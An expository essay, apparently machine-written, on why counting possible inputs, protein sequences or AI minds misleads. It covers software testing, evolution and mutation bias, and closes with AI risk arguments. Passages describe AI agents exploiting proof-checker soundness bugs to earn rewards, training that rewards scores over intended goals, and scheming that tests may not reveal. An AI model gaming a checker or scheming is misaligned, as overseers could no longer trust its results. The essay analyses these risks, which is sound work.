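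Just and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, therefore collected 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. They compared sets of tests that caught a fault with similar sets that missed it. For 73% of the faults, the sets that caught the fault also detected more mutants. For another 10%, seeing this link would have required stronger or new kinds of mutants. The remaining 17% had no such link, so tests could detect every mutant and still miss these faults. The coupling effect does hold for real faults, but much more weakly than Offutt's figure suggests.

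Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to coincide to cause a failure. A crash that happens whenever a file is empty requires one condition, while a crash that happens only if the file is empty and the printer is off requires two. The table shows the cumulative share of failures for four kinds of software.

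| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. A device with 34 on/off switches has about 17 billion possible settings, but 33 well-chosen tests include every combination of any three switches. The ordering is the same in all four columns, but the figures vary a lot. Testing every pair of conditions would have covered 97% of the failures in medical devices but only 70% of those in the web server.

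How people find failures also affects the count. If people set the switches at random, a fault that needs three particular settings causes a failure in one use in eight, while one that needs 20 causes a failure in about one in a million. Suppose a device has one three-switch fault and 1,000 20-switch faults. After 1,000 uses, its users will almost certainly have met the three-switch fault, but on average only about one of the others. Judging by their failure reports, faults would seem to need few conditions, even though nearly all of the device's faults need 20.

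### When someone looks for the exceptions

Whether those 1,000 rare faults exist hardly matters to ordinary users, but an attacker can set all 20 switches on purpose. If a program has 300 faults and testing removes the 97% that take at most two conditions to trigger, nine faults remain, and an attacker needs only one of them.

The memory error in Lean's runtime shows how far the two rates can differ. The runtime adds 24 to the requested size, and the sum wraps round to a small number if it reaches 2^64, so only 24 of the 2^64 possible sizes trigger the error. Someone trying a billion random sizes a second would need about 24 years on average to hit one. Claude and its fuzzers needed less than a day, because the largest possible number is one of the first things an experienced attacker tries. Giving more weight to inputs with short descriptions would have put this failure near the top of the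 list, even though a count of inputs makes it look almost impossible.

The false Collatz proof needed a much less obvious input. It used an expression that Lean's checker never inspected and that Nanoda wrongly accepted, so both checkers accepted the proof every time, even if they rarely accept other invalid proofs. People writing proofs in the normal way could not have triggered the Lean bug, because another part of Lean would have stopped them first. The failure rate for honest users was therefore zero, which gave no indication of what an attacker could do.

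A failed search is also weaker evidence when the next searcher may use different methods. In August 2026 Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the download tool curl, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had no more vulnerabilities to report. Within days the security company AISLE found six, according to its own account, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026).

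Proofs hold up better against attackers than these regularities do, because a proof about every input holds no matter who chooses the input. An attacker has to target the proof's assumptions instead. Rare bugs in proof checkers therefore matter more when AI agents write the proofs, since an agent rewarded for passing the checker could earn the reward by exploiting a bug. Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura's view that AIs "are really good at exploiting soundness bugs". Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this in Lean without being asked.

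## Protein sequences and mutation bias in evolution

Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so they find bugs that random testing would almost never hit. A well-known argument against evolution is wrong because it treats a guided search as a random one. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order determines how the chain folds and what it can do. There are 20 common amino acids, so a chain of 153 has 20^153 possible sequences, or about 10^199. According to the argument, so few of these do anything useful that mutation could never have found one.

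Supporters of intelligent design, the view that some features of living things need a designer, often cite Douglas Axe's 2004 estimate that as few as 1 in 10^77 sequences of roughly this length perform a given function. *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (The Panda's Thumb, 2007) reports that Stephen Meyer took this figure as the probability of finding a working protein. It also reports that William Dembski, in an expert report for a court case about teaching intelligent design in Dover, Pennsylvania, wrote that Axe's work put such proteins "unequivocally beyond Darwinian explanation".

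### Two estimates, 66 orders of magnitude apart

Axe studied a 153-amino-acid section of TEM-1, an enzyme that lets bacteria break down penicillin. He chose four clusters of ten amino acids and randomly replaced the amino acids in each cluster, using only substitutes that kept the chain's pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling parts. He counted how many of the altered enzymes still let bacteria grow on a low dose of a related antibiotic. About 3 in 10,000 variants worked for two of the clusters, and 1 in 100,000 worked for the third. He found no working variants for the fourth, so the rate was at most about 2 in 100,000.

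From these results, Axe calculated that a position tolerates a random substitution about 38% of the time. For the whole section, that gives 0.38^153, or about 1 in 10^64. Because this extrapolates from 40 positions to 153, small differences in the per-position rate change the result enormously. The two most tolerant clusters alone would have given about 1 in 10^54, and the strictest less than 1 in 10^76.

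The figure of 1 in 10^64 applies only to sequences that already have TEM-1's pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling amino acids. Axe estimated that 1 in 10^33 of all sequences have this pattern, so about 1 in 10^97 would form a working TEM-1 section. He got 1 in 10^77 by allowing for other patterns and other folds that could do the same job.

He also started from a weakened variant of the enzyme, which differed from the natural one at 22% of positions and worked at 25°C but not at 37°C. The natural enzyme tolerates so many mutations that he thought it would hide the minimum requirements for weak activity. Using a weakened variant is a sensible way to look for those requirements, but a variant so close to failing will stop working after changes that a normal enzyme would tolerate. The Panda's Thumb argues that the experiment therefore measured how isolated this fragile variant is,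 and reveals little about how TEM-1 or any other enzyme evolved.

Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak started from random sequences instead, in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001). They made six trillion random chains of 80 amino acids, each attached to the RNA molecule that encoded it, and selected those that stuck to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. The attached RNA let them copy the successful chains and repeat the selection. They found four new ATP-binding proteins that seemed unrelated to each other or to any known protein. Szostak told ASBMB Today that around one in 10^11 sequences was such a protein. Four in six trillion is a lower rate, so his estimate presumably allows for working proteins that were lost during selection.

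Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, raised the further doubt that 10^11 random chains might not contain even one that binds ATP on its own, because the proteins from the first eight rounds seemed to use their attached RNA to hold the ATP. After those rounds, Keefe and Szostak mutated the pool and selected again, which raised the share of proteins that bound ATP from 6.2% to 34%. The best of the resulting proteins bound ATP tightly without any RNA.

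The table sets the two estimates beside others that The Panda's Thumb collected.

| What counts as success | Length in amino acids | Estimated share of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Binding ATP | 80 | 1 in 10^11 |
| Working as chorismate mutase, an enzyme | 93 | 1 in 10^24 |
| Working as the lambda repressor, which switches off genes in a virus | 92 | 1 in 10^63 |
| Doing one particular job, with any fold | About 150 | 1 in 10^77 |
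| Working as the TEM-1 section | 153 | 1 in 10^97 |

Length explains only part of the spread, since the second and third proteins are almost equally long but their estimates differ by 39 orders of magnitude. The tasks and methods also differ. Binding ATP is easier than cutting up another molecule. An experiment that starts from a known protein mostly counts variants of that protein and misses unrelated proteins that do the same job. Several unrelated families of enzymes break down penicillin, for example. An experiment that starts from random chains counts anything that passes the test, which may include proteins that would be useless to a cell.

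If the figure for ATP is about right, a random search would be enough to find a simple function. The Panda's Thumb estimates that 1,000 litres of pond water contain a trillion bacteria. If each of them eventually produced one new random sequence, about ten would bind ATP. At Axe's rate, even the bacteria in every pond on Earth would be very unlikely to produce a functional sequence this way.

### Searching one step at a time

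Neither share is the probability that evolution finds a working protein, because evolution doesn't draw whole sequences at random. Suppose only one sequence of 100 amino acids does a certain job perfectly. There are about 10^130 sequences of that length, so random draws would almost certainly never find it. But suppose also that each correct amino acid helps a little, and that selection keeps every improvement and discards every harmful change. If each mutation changes a random position to a random new amino acid, reaching the target takes about 10,000 mutations on average.

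If a partly correct sequence is useless, selection has no partial progress to preserve, and the search is about as unlikely to succeed as drawing at random. Exactly one sequence in 10^130 is the target whether or not partly correct sequences are useful, so we can't use that share to predict whether a stepwise search will succeed. A large share doesn't guarantee success either. If half of all sequences worked but every change of one amino acid to the current sequence were fatal, a population that could only change one amino acid at a time couldn't reach any of the other working sequences.

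Evolution can reach at least some real proteins by modifying existing ones. Gyges points out in *Counting Arguments and AI* that the proteins we use to see red and green are about 96% alike, so it is fairly easy to make one by modifying the other, although either would be almost impossible to produce from scratch. Gyges compares the single-draw calculation to saying that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. The TEM-1 enzymes also have close relatives that do a different job. These cases show that many working proteins have sequences similar to those of others, but they don't explain how the first member of each family arose. For that question, the share of random sequences that work matters more.

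### Why some forms turn up more often

Counting sequences can be a good guide to what mutation will produce, as long as we count the things that mutation changes. Like proteins, RNA molecules are chains that fold into shapes. Many sequences fold into the same shape, and some shapes have vastly more sequences than others. Biologists call the rule that connects genes to the resulting forms a *genotype–phenotype map*.

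Suppose one shape belongs to 1 in 1,000 sequences and another to 1 in 10 million. If mutation reaches all sequences about equally often, a population that produces 1,000 new sequences per generation will wait about one generation for the first shape and 10,000 for the second. The second shape may be better, but the first has thousands of generations to spread before the second appears. We would miss this head start if we treated all shapes as equally likely. Similarly, randomly sampling a neural network's weights approximated what training produced well, but randomly sampling from its possible functions did not.

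Schaper and Louis tested this reasoning in 2014 with simulated populations. According to *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023), the populations more easily adapted by evolving the RNA shapes that the most sequences produce. In 2022 Johnston and colleagues extended the idea to protein complexes, which are groups of joined protein molecules. Simple, symmetrical complexes were much more common than complicated ones, as expected from the limit that complexity places on probability. The simulations are the cleaner test because the researchers controlled both mutation and selection. In real proteins, symmetry might also be useful to the cell, so selection could account for part of the pattern.

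### Predicting adaptive changes from mutation rates

The strongest evidence comes from individual changes in DNA. DNA has four bases, A, G, C and T. A swap between A and G or between C and T is called a *transition*, and any other swap is a *transversion*. Each base has one possible transition and two possible transversions, so if all mutations were equally likely, there would be half as many transitions as transversions. In a wide range of species, the ratio of transitions to transversions is typically two to four times higher than that.

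If mutation rates affect adaptation, transitions should also be unusually common among the changes that help organisms survive. Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017), in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, tested this with beneficial protein changes that had evolved more than once, including changes that made insects resistant to insecticides and changes that helped birds adapt to high altitude. Cano and colleagues' 2023 review lists 132 transitions and 99 transversions for adaptation in nature, where equal rates would predict 77 and 154. In laboratory experiments, the totals were 304 and 83.

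In *Transition bias influences the evolution of antibiotic resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, Payne, Menardo and colleagues (2019) studied drug resistance in the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. One of their comparisons largely avoids the objection that transitions may simply be more useful. A single mutation can replace the amino acid methionine with isoleucine in three ways, of which one is a transition and two are transversions. All three produce the same protein, so they should be about equally useful. If each were equally likely to occur, there would be half as many transitions as transversions. According to the 2023 review, one of the two datasets contained 88 transitions and 49 transversions, and the other contained 96 and 39.

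A simple formula shows how mutation and selection combine. When useful mutations are so rare that one spreads through the population before the next appears, the rate of a given change is

R = N × μ × π

where N is the population size, μ is the rate at which the mutation arises in each individual, and π is the probability that a new copy spreads to the whole population. For two competing changes, N cancels:

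R₁/R₂ = (μ₁/μ₂) × (π₁/π₂)

A mutation that arises 30 times as often as another but is half as likely to spread once it arises will spread about 15 times as often.

These proportions are realistic. The review describes an experiment by MacLean and colleagues in which 284 bacterial cultures evolved resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin. The measured mutation rates varied 30-fold, but the probabilities of spreading varied only about twofold. The two most frequent resistance mutations gave only a middling advantage, and how often a mutation evolved was roughly proportional to its mutation rate.

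Similar results come from patients. For the leukaemia drug imatinib, a resistance mutation's likelihood of arising is a better predictor of how common it is than its benefit to the cancer cells. In bowel cancers that resist cetuximab, one mutation is common even though others would give the cells a greater advantage. Chemotherapy damages DNA in a way that makes this mutation more frequent. A doctor predicting resistance would need to know which mutations arise easily, as well as which would benefit the cancer most.

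### How accurate the predictions are

Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions*, measured the effect of mutation rates across thousands of adaptive changes in three species. They sorted the changes into 354 types, according to the three-letter stretch of DNA that changed (a *codon*) and the new amino acid. Their model is

expected number of changes ∝ f × μ^β

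where f is how common the original codon is and μ is the mutation rate, which they took from separate studies. If β is 0, mutation rates make no difference, and if β is 1, doubling a rate doubles the expected number of adaptive changes.

| Species | Adaptive changes | β | Correlation of predicted and observed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast | 713 | 1.05 | 0.68 |
| *E. coli* | 602 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
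| Tuberculosis bacterium | 4,413 | 0.85 | 0.16 |

In all three species β was close to 1, so mutation rates had a roughly proportional effect. But the correlations show that the model predicted individual types of change well only in yeast. Very few mutations make the tuberculosis bacterium resistant to any given drug, and one of them accounted for 445 of the 4,413 changes. We can't tell from mutation rates alone where in the DNA a change would defeat a drug. Once we know which changes would help the organism, we can use the rates to help predict which of them will happen first.

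Two experiments show that mutation bias affects how bacteria adapt, rather than just correlating with it. Couce and colleagues exposed strains of *E. coli* with different mutation biases to an antibiotic, and each strain tended to become resistant through the kind of mutation it produced most. Horton and colleagues studied bacteria that had lost the ability to swim. One strain regained it through the same mutation more than 95% of the time, while another did so in many different ways. The first strain had a hotspot, a stretch of DNA that mutates unusually often. When the researchers removed the hotspot without altering any protein, the first strain stopped relying on that mutation. When they added the hotspot to the second strain, it began relying on the same mutation.

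### The case for selection

The traditional view in evolutionary biology is that populations already contain plenty of variation, so selection determines the outcome and mutation rates hardly matter. This is right under some conditions. Suppose a common mutation arises once in 10 generations, and a rarer but more useful one once in 1,000. In a small population, the common mutation will usually spread first. In a population 1,000 times as large, the rare mutation arises about once per generation, so both are soon present and the more useful one tends to spread. In simulations by Cano and colleagues, β fell from about 1 towards 0 as the supply of mutations increased.

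Critics have also argued that selection could explain the excess of transitions. Lyons and Lauring attributed it to selection against transversions in two RNA viruses. Svensson and Berger suggested that selection might happen to favour the changes that mutation also favours. If so, mutation rates would seem to predict adaptation without causing it.

Gitschlag, Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2025), in *Molecular adaptation reflects taxon-specific mutational biases*, responded with data from 14 species and 5,488 adaptive changes. When a type of mutation was more frequent in one species than in others, it also tended to contribute more to that species' adaptation. If transitions were common among adaptive changes because they are generally more useful, they should be common in every species, whatever its mutation rates. Doubling a type's odds among new mutations was associated with multiplying its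 odds among adaptive changes by about 1.6. The analysis allowed for any preference that all the species share, and the result held whichever species the researchers left out. Where researchers have measured how useful individual changes are, the most useful ones have not been those that mutation produces most often.

This makes the selection-only explanation unlikely for these data, most of which come from short laboratory experiments with microbes. Gitschlag and colleagues say their results don't apply directly to traits, such as human height, that depend on a great many genes. Such traits can change a lot through new combinations of existing variants, without a new mutation.

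Even in microbes, the predictions may get worse over time, because adaptation uses up the useful mutations that arise most easily, and the most common types of mutation may then become the least likely to help. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, tested this in *E. coli*, where about 54% of single-base mutations are normally transitions, by making strains that ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, strains that favoured the normally rare types had access to a wider range of beneficial mutations. In strains that exaggerated the normal bias, beneficial mutations were up to ten times scarcer.

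A mutation that arises easily may not be the best one in the long run. *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments* found that a hotspot can allow fast, repeatable adaptation while masking other mutations that would have worked better.

### Is the AI argument the same mistake?

Gyges's essay is mainly about AI and argues that predictions of certain doom repeat the creationist error. Its main target is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In 2008 Yudkowsky noted that any claim about every mind that can be specified in a trillion bits has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. In 2013 he wrote that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function", meaning random preferences, would do nothing we see as worthwhile.

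Gyges replies that nobody builds AI by picking a mind at random. The closest real equivalent is a large, untrained network with random weights, which produces noise or nothing. Developers train models on human writing and usually start from something similar to an earlier model, so most of the minds in Yudkowsky's count have no realistic chance of existing. Belrose and Pope had used overfitting to make a related point about training.

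Gyges finds the same error in an argument that AI can't work. In a 2024 paper, Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued that achieving human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable. To illustrate the difficulty, they estimated that roughly 10^270 situations could arise in a 15-minute conversation. Gyges answers that almost all of these are nonsense that no sensible program would produce, and that even a phone's autocorrect does better than chance without checking every possibility. Language models now hold such conversations routinely, so the illustration is a poor guide to what learning can do.

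The comparison is fair but limited. We can learn as little about training from a uniform count of possible minds as we can about evolution from a uniform count of proteins, and for the same reason. But creationists use their count to argue that something we can observe couldn't have happened naturally. Working proteins exist, and the evidence that they evolved is overwhelming, so we know the count is misleading. Nobody has yet built a superintelligent AI, friendly or otherwise, so we can't check the count of possible minds in the same way.

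Evolution is also good at producing working proteins because "working" means helping the organism survive and reproduce, which is what selection favours. AI training rewards good scores rather than the good goals developers want, so drug resistance is a closer comparison. The cultures exposed to rifampicin show how effective a stepwise search can be, but the resistance it found would harm any patient the bacteria might infect. Someone who expected no resistance because so few sequences confer it would have made the creationist's mistake, but it would be just as wrong to assume that an effective search will find what doctors want.

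Gyges accepts much of this, including that AI isn't inherently safe, that some values concerning humans are bad for humans, and that careless developers could cause a disaster. Gyges is optimistic because researchers can study their current models and move on from them in small steps, and sees a serious danger only if they badly misjudge the size of a step or how well they understand those models. This is reasonable for a bad step that shows up in tests, but not for scheming.

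Unequal probabilities don't always support optimism. The *No Free Lunch* theorems state that any two optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Gyges points out that the theorems fail under Solomonoff's prior, because it favours simplicity. But Hubinger's argument for schemers relies on a similar preference. Dropping the assumption that all goals are equally likely removes one argument for doom, but leaves open whether the true probabilities favour good goals or bad ones.

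Gyges also goes too far in treating nearly every confident prediction of doom as a count. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will match ours, however developers train it. Gyges says this makes sense only as a comparison of the sizes of two sets. But a tiny probability can come from something other than counting minds. If success requires 20 independent things to go right and each has an even chance, the probability of success is about one in a million. The book's claim is about the results of training, so it needs evidence about training, which a count of possible minds can't provide.

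Mallen and Shlegeris's model of how training selects motives has the same form as the formula for competing mutations, with a prior in place of the mutation rates. Biologists could measure mutation rates separately, often in populations they had largely shielded from selection. Nobody has made a comparable measurement for AI systems' motives.
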